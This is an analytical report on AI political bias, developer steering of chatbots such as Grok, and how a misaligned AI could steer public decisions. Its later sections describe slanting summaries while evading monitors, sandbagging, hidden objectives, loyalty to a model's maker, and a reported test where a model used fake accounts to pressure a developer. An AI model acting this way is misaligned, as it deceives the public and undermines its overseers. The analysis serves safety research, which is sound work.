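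The official's position has limits too. An official who overestimates what the middle resident will accept ends up with 60. Residents who expect a second offer may also reject the first one. In many places, they can vote the official out.

An AI system that drafts a budget for a committee has a weaker version of the same power. The committee can rewrite the draft, but rewriting takes work. If its members want 100 and would accept a miss of up to 10 to avoid that work, they will let through anything from 90 to 110. If they later lose the staff who understood the figures, rewriting becomes harder, and they may accept a miss of up to 30. The range then widens to between 70 and 130, which gives the system most of the official's power even though its formal position hasn't changed.

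### Chatbots beside news sites and search engines

Stefan Geiß, of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compared AI chatbots with search engines and news websites during Norway's 2025 election campaign. When users asked ordinary questions, the chatbots emphasised nearly the same issues and candidates as the news did. The main difference was that chatbots gave all the major parties roughly equal attention, while the news concentrated on the large ones.

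If a chatbot mostly passes on the editors' priorities, it adds little power of its own, at least over which issues voters consider. But giving parties equal attention favors small parties over large ones. With nine parties, each gets about 11% of the attention, whether it has 5% of the vote or 28%. Large parties may therefore see bias in an arrangement that small parties consider fair.

When users mentioned personal details such as their occupation or ideology, the chatbots shifted markedly towards other issues and parties, depending on the query. A newspaper can't tailor its front page to each reader in this way. Geiß warns that users and chatbots could reinforce each other, so that people see more and more of their own side. But a small accompanying survey of voters suggested that chatbots currently have little impact, because few people use them this way and most who do ask ordinary questions.

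In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) found more political bias in search engines than in language models. Before the 2024 European Parliament and American presidential elections, they used automated browsers to enter neutral queries such as "who should I vote for". They collected about 4,360 pages of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot similar questions, and counted the parties, politicians and issues that came up.

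In the five European countries studied, radical-right parties' share of political mentions in Google's results was 30 percentage points above their share in the polls. Part of this gap reflects heavy press coverage of these parties, but their share of mentions on Google was still 17 points above their share of media coverage. In the United States, 83% of the issues in Google's results matter more to Republicans. Excluding the economy, which nearly everyone cares about, the figure was 62%.

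The two language models were more balanced. ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than polls would predict, though not more than the media did, and it mentioned the Greens more than most benchmarks would predict. Both models declined to answer some questions. But the comparison is lopsided because Damião and colleagues had only about 200 answers from the models, all from 2024 versions. They also counted mentions without recording whether they were favourable, so a headline attacking a far-right party counted the same as one praising it.

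Some models draw on fewer news outlets than Google News does. When Minici and colleagues asked for the latest stories on 24 topics, Google News returned stories from about 20 different outlets per topic over the week, compared with 11 for GPT-4o-Mini and 13 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.0 Flash used 15, which wasn't clearly fewer than Google News. A system can therefore be fair to the parties and still draw on a narrower range of publications.

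To test what people learn, Luettgau and colleagues had 1,147 British adults research two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19) using either a chatbot or an ordinary search engine. Both methods increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search engine users. The research also made participants' opinions slightly more progressive, by about the same amount with either method.

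In a further trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told some chatbots to be persuasive or to flatter users' existing beliefs, and found no difference from ordinary chatbots. This seems to conflict with the large persuasion effects in other experiments. One possible reason is that each persuasive chatbot argued for a randomly chosen side, so pushes towards true and false statements could have cancelled out in the average. The trials are good evidence that an ordinary chatbot is no worse than a search engine for checking facts, but much weaker evidence about a chatbot whose facts are all true but mainly support one side.

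In a survey across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search. But only 9% used chatbots for news, so close to half of those users said they usually check the source. People tend to exaggerate such habits, so search users, too, probably check less often than they say. The chatbot figure will probably fall if less interested people start using chatbots.

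### AI in government offices

Governments have begun to use AI closer to the point of decision. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed a law that ChatGPT had drafted. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who introduced it, had asked ChatGPT for a rule to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He did not tell the other councillors that ChatGPT had written the text until after the vote.

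The councillors could have amended the text like any other bill. But they thought a colleague had written it, so they had no reason to ask what a language model might have added or left out. A rule requiring members to disclose AI drafting would have given them that reason with almost no extra work.

In 2025 the Scottish Government used Consult, a tool developed by the British government's AI team, to analyse more than 2,000 consultation responses about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The tool proposed themes for each open question, officials checked and revised them, and the tool then sorted the responses by theme.

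The choice of themes matters most here, much as the first question did in the flying club. If forty people suggest licensing the premises and the list only has a theme for licensing practitioners, the tool will file their suggestion under the wrong heading or under "other". Officials can catch this by reading a random sample of the original responses before they approve the list. If they only tidy the list the tool gives them, they will probably miss it.

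Human analysts also have to draw up a list of themes, and the public seldom sees how they do it. A ministry that uses an AI tool can rerun the analysis on a different model and compare the two lists, but this check only helps if someone carries it out.

### Where AI already has more power, and where it has less

A single AI assistant can already play a part in a wider range of decisions than any human gatekeeper, such as an editor or committee chair. The same model can explain a ballot measure in Ohio, draft a by-law in Brazil and sort consultation responses in Edinburgh on the same afternoon. Search engines have a similar range, but they mostly point to what other people wrote. Assistants can also tailor their emphasis to each user far more finely than a newspaper or channel can.

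AI assistants have less power than editors and feeds to put a new subject in front of the public, because most users still start the conversation. This may change. OpenAI launched a daily briefing, ChatGPT Pulse, in September 2025, and an assistant that opens the conversation every morning selects subjects for its users, as an editor does for readers.

Chatbots probably still have less power over elections than Fox News. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox shifted the vote by 0.4 to 0.7 points in the towns that got it. If 8% of voters used a politically biased chatbot and it moved 2% of them from one side to the other, the vote would shift by 0.16 points. At the same rate, the chatbot would match the lower Fox estimate if 20% of voters used it and the higher one if 35% did. Those shares are plausible within a few years, since about half of American adults already use chatbots for something.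 However, the 2% is an invented figure, and the 8%, which comes from an American survey, was spread across several companies' products.

AI has little competition as a source of information about local decisions. Many towns have no newspaper that would report on a change to the bus routes, so a chatbot may be the only source a resident can find that explains it. National surveys of where people get their news don't show this. We would learn more by surveying one town a week after a local vote.

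Chairs and officials still have much more influence than AI wherever a rule lets them control what goes to a vote. AI's relative influence grows when the people who receive its drafts can no longer write their own. A council could measure this dependence by drafting a few bills each year without AI and recording how long they take and how much they differ from the AI's versions. AI would have more influence than the chair if the council agreed to vote only on options from the AI's shortlist, which it could do by adding one line to its standing orders.

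## What developers have done with this power

Elon Musk's social network, X, has a feature called "Explain this post" that uses Grok, the chatbot developed by Musk's company xAI, to add background to another user's post. Tsirtsis and colleagues used this feature to test whether a platform's instructions can slant what people read about a political subject.

### One line in X's instructions

The researchers chose 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, each from a different account. They sent each post to Grok five times with the instructions that X publishes for the feature, and let Grok search X and the web. Each reply contained three one-sentence claims, for a total of 1,170. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, then classified each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

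When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most of the claims supported it and only 4% opposed it. The rate of support was about 24 percentage points higher for pro-life posts, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38 points. Tsirtsis and colleagues call this gap the support bias.

These gaps don't show that X caused the tilt, because the pro-life posts might simply have been easier to support. So the researchers took the four guidelines on what makes a good answer out of X's instructions, one at a time, and repeated the experiment without each. Only one guideline clearly increased both biases, the instruction to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for boldly unconcerned with what others think). This guideline added about 0.20 to the support bias, and without it neither bias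 was clearly different from zero. The posts and the judging model stayed the same, so quirks in either are unlikely to explain the change.

The audit does not show that anybody intended the tilt. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and whoever wrote it may only have wanted Grok to be sceptical of newspapers. The removal test was possible only because X had published its instructions. If a rival kept its instructions secret, its system could have a larger tilt and outsiders couldn't run this test. A list of the tilts that auditors have traced will therefore make open companies look worse than secretive ones.

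The result is also narrow, because the posts date from 2016 and cover one topic. The researchers rebuilt the feature through xAI's interface for programmers, so the live version may behave differently.

### What xAI changed in 2025

Some of Grok's other instructions more obviously favoured particular people or claims. In February 2025, users found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed this, according to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025). He blamed an employee who had not asked for approval, and said that Musk had played no part and that xAI had removed the instruction once people pointed it out. The instruction closely fits the definition of steering, since it kept facts from users without arguing for anything.

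On 14 May 2025, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said in a statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that xAI had ignored reporters' questions for more than a day and that someone had deleted many of the replies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts (the standing instructions a model is given before each conversation) and to stop employees from changing them without a review.

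In both cases xAI admitted that someone had added a slanted instruction but denied that the company had approved it. If that is true, neither case is an example of developer-directed AI, because the company didn't choose the slant, but one employee could slant a widely used chatbot without anyone checking. If it is false, the company steered its users and then lied about it. Outsiders can't tell which is true without xAI's internal records.

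xAI made no such denial about its changes in July 2025. It instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views that had evidence behind them. Fortune (2025) noted that it was unclear whether Musk was behind the changes. But Musk did promise one change in public. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a concern of Musk's own, according to KRWG (2025).

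This is the strongest public evidence of intent in any of the Grok cases. The owner objected to a political answer and promised to change it, and the new answer matched the owner's views. But the evidence covers only one question, and chatbots can answer the same question differently on different days.

The New York Times tested the changes more systematically by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData (2025). So xAI could change Grok's politics, but not very precisely.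 The leftward movement on abortion contrasts with the pro-life tilt that Tsirtsis and colleagues later found in "Explain this post".

A model can also follow its owner's views without being told to. Grok 4, released that July, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a sensitive question. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and had then looked up what xAI or Musk might have said to align itself with the company. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI added an instruction against this and said a fix to the model itself would follow.

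These cases are known because somebody noticed them, and clumsy steering is easier to notice. One chatbot, for example, answered baseball questions with South African politics. The bookselling experiment showed that models can conceal persuasion fairly well when instructed to. The clumsiness of the known cases is therefore weak evidence that developers can't steer carefully, and little evidence of how often they try.

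### Omissions under Chinese law

In China, the government openly sets political requirements for AI services. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. In early 2025, the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek declined to discuss the 1989 killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square.

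The rules are public, so readers don't have to infer a motive. The cause of a particular omission is harder to identify. A model trained largely on text that censors had already cleared might leave out the events they removed without any instruction from its developer. Users who get a refusal know that something is missing, but they may not notice when a history of modern China skips from 1988 to 1990.

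### Leans without a known cause

If developers routinely gave models their own politics, models from companies with different politics should lean in different directions. The evidence on this is mixed. In a study described by Stanford's business school, more than 10,000 Americans rated answers to 30 political questions from 24 models made by eight companies, including xAI. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. A shared cause, such as similar training text, explains this better than eight separate decisions to favour the left.

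A test before the 2026 midterms found the opposite pattern. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that a research group called Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American races, three times each. Convovo told the models to name one candidate and not to be evasive.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
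| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |

Anyone who treats Grok's lean as proof that Musk ordered it should also treat GPT's even more lopsided lean as proof against OpenAI. Web searches may account for some of the difference. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) says that Grok drew partly on conservative sources, and that without web access it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases. But a developer can influence which sources a model searches. The researchers also noticed extra hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests, so an auditor who relies on the published prompt may be missing some of the instructions. The test also doesn't show what most voters would have seen, because both companies' consumer apps refused to answer the same question.

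Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Grok writes, allowed a more direct test of whether a system serves its owner's political interests. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. Software estimated, sentence by sentence, whether the author seemed to support conservatives or liberals. About 90% of Republicans' biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with only about half of Democrats'. The difference followed the politicians' own ideology, with the most conservative politicians' biographies reading as more conservative on Grokipedia and the most liberal ones' as more liberal. This may be because Grok writes about each politician in the voice of their supporters.

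Koch and Posztos then looked at 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000. Their biographies had shifted to the right by 0.172 on the software's scale, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference could easily be chance. With so few politicians, the test could have missed slight favouritism, but it rules out an extra shift more than half the size of other Republicans' shift.

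Grok seems able to detect a slant in its own writing. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four models, including Grok, to judge articles about members of governments. It found that Grokipedia favoured most politicians, especially those on the economic right, and that Grok also rated Grokipedia's articles as biased. This suggests that the slant may depend on how xAI set up the writing task as well as on the model, but it doesn't show what anybody at xAI wanted.

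X also has a tool it could use for steering. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) reports that Grok can label every post in X's ranking system as left, right or neutral. A comment in the code describes the label as only for tracking metrics, and nothing in the released code uses it to rank posts. Auditors would need to see the settings X actually runs to be sure the same is true of the live service.

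### What a company could gain or lose

A developer's most obvious motive for steering users is money, which could come from lighter taxes and regulation or from sponsored recommendations. An owner with strong political convictions might also steer users even if doing so lost money.

Governments can reward or punish companies for their models' politics. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 Vice President JD Vance accused the makers of nearly every major model of building secular and progressive views into its answers. A company could respond to such pressure by removing a real bias, or by adding one that the government likes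 and calling it neutrality. The second response becomes safer if governments punish only bias against themselves. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, objects that Vance's accusation may leave out the one owner who has been caught building views into a model's answers.

Users are a weaker check on political slant than they might seem, even if AI companies follow their customers' politics as American newspapers mostly did. Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to what he calls OpenAI's "woke AI", so some of its customers may want a slant to the right, in which case the slant could be marketing, conviction or both.

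A leaked instruction should embarrass a company more if it breaks the company's promise to be fair. xAI says Grok is politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to be even-handed. OpenAI and Anthropic also test their models for political bias. But the February and May incidents had modest immediate consequences for xAI, which reversed the changes, explained itself and promised more openness.

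The law may add little to this. The European Union's AI Act treats systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence elections or how people vote. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that the biases they found are legal, and that X's feature falls outside this category because influencing votes isn't its stated purpose. A company that steers people secretly is unlikely to state that purpose, so its system could fall outside the category too.

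Employees could refuse to take part or tell the press. This protection is probably weaker when a tilt requires one line in a system prompt than when it requires retraining a model, which involves many people and leaves many records.

### What would show intent

Developers can clearly bias a model, and there is partial evidence that they have done so. But none of these cases shows a company trying to win a particular vote.

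The clearest proof of intent would be internal messages in which someone stated the political effect they wanted. Test records could be nearly as good. If a company tested ten wordings of a guideline, measured how each changed answers about a ballot measure, and kept the one that helped its side, the result would be hard to call an accident. A secret instruction that applied only to questions about that measure would also be strong evidence, especially if the company left it out of the published prompt.

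A company's response to an audit can also be evidence. If X learns which guideline tilts Grok's explanations and keeps it, X can no longer say it didn't know about the effect, though that won't prove what the guideline's author originally wanted.

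## What a misaligned system would need in order to steer

Suppose two AI systems summarise public consultations for town councils that are deciding whether to limit the use of AI in their planning offices. The first learned from its training text to open with the cost of any new rule, including rules on fishing or fire doors. The second opens with whatever makes a limit on AI less likely to pass. In a town that is short of money, both lead with cost, and their summaries may be identical. In a rich town whose councillors worry about privacy, the first still leads with cost, but the second leads with the privacy safeguards that the planning office already has.

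The first system has a lean, while the second is steering toward an aim, because it changes its emphasis to get the same result from different audiences. Such an aim doesn't require consciousness or anything like human desire. As far as anyone can tell, the tilts that Tsirtsis and colleagues found in edited posts are leans, but nobody has checked whether they change with the audience.

### Four requirements

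To steer collective decisions for its own ends, a system would need:

1. a preference about how those decisions turn out, such as fewer legal limits on AI;
2. the ability to recognise when a choice of frame could affect one of them, and which frame would help;
3. enough consistency for separate conversations to push the same way;
4. enough restraint to keep each answer plausible, so that nobody has a reason to investigate.

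The second requirement, that the system can predict how its work will affect the decision, is harder to meet than it looks. A system given a folder of consultation responses may have no way of knowing whether its summary will decide the matter or go unread. Even John Rutledge, who had spent the summer of 1787 with the other delegates to the Constitutional Convention, misjudged what his motion would do.

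The third and fourth requirements conflict. A system that favoured its side at every opportunity would leave a pattern that testers could find, so it would have to hold back wherever a slanted answer would look odd. In May 2025, someone changed Grok's instructions without this restraint, and users soon noticed.

### Copies that don't need to communicate

Copies of a model could push in the same direction without communicating, just as thermostats of the same make in a thousand houses all turn on the heating on a cold night. If training has left the model with a disposition to make limits on AI look costly, every copy has it from the start.

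Some safeguards rely on monitoring messages between copies of a model. In a February 2026 risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that a complex plan would have trouble spreading between copies because the channels available to them, such as shared code and internal messages, are in plain text and monitored by people or software. If unusual material reached hundreds of copies over a few days, somebody would probably see it. But this safeguard can't catch a disposition that every copy already has, because it doesn't need to spread.

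A shared disposition is not always enough, though. Suppose copies of one model advise the nine members of a committee choosing among three routes for a road, and the model disfavours route 1. Four members will vote for route 1 whatever they read, and the other five will follow their copies' advice. If all five of those copies promote route 2, route 2 wins by five votes to four. If three promote route 2 and two promote route 3, route 1 wins with four votes.

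Copies that saw the same documents and the same question would usually pick the same route. But members ask different questions, and one may have uploaded a paper that makes route 3 look better. The copies need only their shared disposition for a simple push, such as making every limit on AI look expensive. For the agenda tricks in the council and flying-club examples, someone must know what the other voters want and what they will be asked next, which scattered copies often wouldn't.

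### Slow and deniable, or quick and visible

Agenda control would suit a misaligned system because each step is small and always has an innocent explanation. It also involves no single act, like stealing a password, that a monitor could be set to block. OpenAI's published rules forbid steering and list selective emphasis and omission as examples, but it is hard to say which sentence of an accurate summary breaks such a rule.

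The method may not leave traces in a model's written reasoning either. In its February report, Anthropic warns that when the way to sandbag, or deliberately perform badly, is obvious from the context, a model might not reason about it at all, which would leave monitors nothing to detect. The same could be true of choosing which fact to put first, which is at least as simple.

The main objection is that a system able to plan a campaign of steering through agendas and frames might have quicker ways to get what it wants. It could corrupt the research its developer relies on, or deceive one important official. Changing the law through framing might take years, and the developer would have replaced the model several times by then. Waiting makes sense only if the model's successors are likely to share its preferences, or if its preferences are about what happens after it is replaced.

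An incident in 2026 fits this reply because a model that needed a person's approval sought it through pressure rather than subtle changes of emphasis. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code.

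However, this was a hacking test with internet access and the usual cyber safeguards switched off, so quick routes were available. A system that only summarises consultations can influence decisions almost only through what it emphasises. The reply is therefore strongest for AI agents with many tools and weakest for the systems a ministry is most likely to use.

### Do models have preferences about the world?

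In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences by making 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers swapped the order of the options and repeated the questions because a model's answers can vary.

They then gave each outcome *x* an average score μ and a spread σ, chosen to fit the answers as well as possible. The chance that a model picks *x* over *y* is

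P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If property rights score 1 and the parrot scores 0, each with a spread of 0.5, the model picks property rights about 92% of the time. When scores like these predict a model's choices well, its preferences are coherent.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes produced a cycle, compared with 25% for coin flips. Some models also valued AIs above humans. If these answers reflect real motives, the first requirement is partly met.

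Later work gives reasons to doubt that models have coherent preferences. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) qualitatively varied the statements that models evaluated and checked, among other things, whether their preferences changed in a consistent order. For example, a model that prefers a mild injury to a severe one should rank a moderate injury between them. Current models were substantially less coherent than earlier work had suggested.

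*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether the stated preferences affect what models do. Direct encouragement changed the quality of their work. The researchers also offered outcomes that the models had ranked highly as rewards for good work, and concluded that coherent choices in a questionnaire are not evidence that the preferences motivate behavior elsewhere. This is probably the most important objection to reading political aims into the 2025 results. It isn't conclusive, because working harder for a promised reward differs from slanting a summary to produce an outcome, and a model might not treat the promise as real.

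Context can also change a model's preferences. The preferences that Mazeika and colleagues measured persisted when the questions were reworded or translated into seven languages, but those changes affect the form of the question and not the job the model is doing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that the deployment setting reshapes a model's preferences. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) suggests treating a model as a population instead of an individual, with preferences that have a stable centre but vary sharply between contexts.

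Swings like these would weaken steering but might not end it. Suppose a model detects half of the occasions on which its framing matters, and on those occasions pushes towards its preferred outcome 60% of the time and away from it 40%. Its net push is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4), or a tenth of that of a perfectly consistent system. If the right frame moves two voters in 100, this model moves one in 500 on average. In the earlier example of 1,000 local votes, it would change about five outcomes instead of 50.

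### Loyalty to the developer

Models might plausibly favour the interests of the company that made them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 differently worded requests. They measured whether each company's models gave kinder responses about their own maker's controversies than about other companies'.

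Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI gave more favourable answers about their own makers than about others, which is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.00001). There was no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean that answers were always favourable to the maker and always unfavourable to everyone else. One of the more extreme answers, from a DeepSeek model, was that an accusation by OpenAI was no reason to regulate DeepSeek more, and that OpenAI itself faced lawsuits over copyrighted data.

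The finding bears on the third requirement. A small bias can persist on average across hundreds of stories and many wordings, and Finke and Casper note that ordinary use wouldn't reveal it. The finding bears less on the first requirement, because they leave open whether developers intended the bias, caused it by accident, or trained models that developed it as a form of misalignment. Models from three of the seven companies showed no sign of it, so differences in training seem a more likely cause than an aim that emerges in every capable model.

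Favouring a company is also different from favouring AI. When Anthropic had models grade work they knew was their own, Claude Sonnet 4.5 modestly favoured its own work where quality was a matter of judgement, while Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed effectively no preference for theirs.

Testers could use summaries of policy consultations to tell whether a model favours its maker or the survival of AI systems. They might ask for three summaries, one on taxing AI companies, one on requiring companies to delete old models, and one on bus lanes. A model loyal to its maker should slant the tax summary, while one that favoured the survival of AI systems should slant the deletion summary, even if deletion would cost the company almost nothing. The bus lane summary would show whether the model slants summaries against new rules in general.

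### Finding an aim that someone has hidden

Researchers can test whether a hidden aim would be detected by training one into a model. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward, even when users wouldn't want it. Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data found the aim, while the team that could only send the model questions did not.

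Most ministries and outside testers have limited access to models, as the losing team did, and auditors can fail even with more access. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and a second team could not reliably tell them apart from ordinary models.

Planting an aim in a model can help researchers measure how strongly a clean audit suggests that a model has no such aim, but not how often aims arise unplanned. To test for steering more closely, researchers could plant a preference about one kind of vote in half of a set of models, leave the others unaltered, and ask auditors which were which. The unaltered models are needed because auditors who expect to find an aim may mistake an ordinary lean for one.

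### What Anthropic's risk reports rest on

Anthropic's February report lists almost exactly this danger, "decision sabotage within major governments", among eight ways a misaligned model could help cause a catastrophe. The model would serve its own interests by influencing what information and ideas reach decision-makers. Anthropic thought this would take frequent misaligned actions of moderate complexity.

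Anthropic's main reassurance was that it had found no consistent aim of this kind in the model. It rated this as strong, reasoning that tests ought to reveal an aim the model acted on so often, but it described the tests relevant to government use as "very lightweight". It gave moderate weight to governments' slow adoption of AI and little to monitoring, because it sees much less of what happens on other organisations' systems than on its own.

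By August, Anthropic had more capable models and had raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) starts its argument from the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include that those capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes, and that models may more often recognise when they are being tested.

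METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted its methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

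Models' limited ability is less reassuring about steering than about, say, a model copying itself to an outside server, which Anthropic rated as highly complex. Current models are well able to slant a summary, as the experiments with biased summaries showed. They may still lack the judgement to know which summaries matter, but that is likely to improve as they become more capable.

### Has it happened?

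None of these studies or incidents shows a model steering a collective decision for its own ends. Mythos 5 put pressure on one person while pursuing a task its testers had set. The models in *Corporate Loyalty* favoured their makers, but no vote was at stake. In high-stakes simulations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues saw AI agents mislabel transcripts to influence what happened later. This method is the closest to steering a collective decision, because a false label, like a slanted summary, influences whoever relies on it next. However, no real decision depended on the labels.

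The lack of a known case is only modestly reassuring while so few people are in a position to see one. In February, Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage in outside customers' use of its models and relied on voluntary reports from users or researchers.

The most worrying finding would be that a model, in ordinary use, tilted its advice towards an interest of AI systems that its developer didn't share, and changed its emphasis for different audiences to keep favouring the same outcome. Anthropic names two other findings that would undermine its February assessment. One is a study showing that a model could get past Anthropic's whole set of audits and still follow one of the eight routes. The other is credible evidence that a major government relied on a language model heavily enough for it to influence high-stakes decisions. There would be less reason for concern if auditors regularly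 caught planted preferences about votes and then, using the same methods, found none in the models that governments actually use.

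## How to measure a tilt when no neutral version exists

An auditor who suspects that an assistant slants its summaries needs a baseline to compare them with. For edited posts this is fairly easy, because the auditor can use the user's draft. A summary has no such draft, so the auditor has to choose a substitute for a neutral version, and that choice can determine whether the audit finds a slant.

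Suppose a city must close a £10 million budget gap. Of the thousand residents who respond to a consultation, 450 want to cut services, 350 want to raise property tax, and 200 want to end a tax discount for data centres. Either service cuts or a property-tax rise could close the whole gap, while ending the discount would bring in £4 million. An assistant has to summarise this on one page for the council.

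The data-centre option would get a third of the page if every option got equal space, a fifth if space were proportional to the number of responses, and about a sixth if it were proportional to the money involved. It might get half if the page focused on what the councillors know least about. Each rule is defensible, and each helps somebody. The wording raises the same problem, since "ending a discount" and "raising taxes on data centres" describe the same policy. If the assistant listed the options in random order, the advantage of coming first would even out over many summaries, but somebody would still have to decide which options to list.

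### Matching requests from opposite sides

A paired-prompt test gives a model matching requests from opposite sides and compares its answers. The tester can check whether the model helped a Democrat as much as a Republican without knowing what a perfect answer about healthcare looks like.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A pair might ask a model to argue for each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison slightly favours some models, because Anthropic tested Claude with its usual system prompt and GPT-5 without one.

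The Center for AI Safety's benchmark looks for subtler differences. Phan and colleagues picked 50 pairs of subjects by hand, such as socialism and capitalism, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked each model to explain how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is, using five wordings, which makes 1,000 pairs of answers. An AI judge then compared the two answers in each pair, using a list of 38 techniques in seven categories:

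- information selection, such as citing only the studies that suit one side
- framing and emphasis, such as burying a point in the middle of a paragraph
- loaded or evasive language
- agency and causality, such as blaming one side's failures on character and the other's on bad luck
- sourcing and authority
- rhetorical deflection, such as answering a criticism by pointing to an opponent's faults
- epistemic double standards, such as demanding more proof from one side

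The benchmark produces two scores. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% on Sentiment Consistency, which would be 100% if the judge saw no bias in any pair. It scored 76.3% on Helpfulness Consistency, which depends on how directly and fully the model did what each prompt asked.

Neither score measures whether a model favours one side overall. The judge records which side each pair of answers favours, but the Sentiment Consistency score doesn't use this record, so a model that favoured the left in half the pairs and the right in the other half would score as badly as one that always favoured the left. Helpfulness Consistency is an average over single answers, so a model that helped the left fully and the right only half as well would score 75%, the same as one that gave both sides three-quarters of the help they wanted.

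The two tests also give different results. Phan and colleagues also ran Anthropic's test on GPT-5.5, which scored 90%. One reason for the difference may be how many things the judge checks. Anthropic points out that the more dimensions a test includes, the fewer models will pass it. If each of 38 checks independently had a 3% chance of picking up an accidental difference between two fair answers, the judge would find at least one difference in 69% of pairs.

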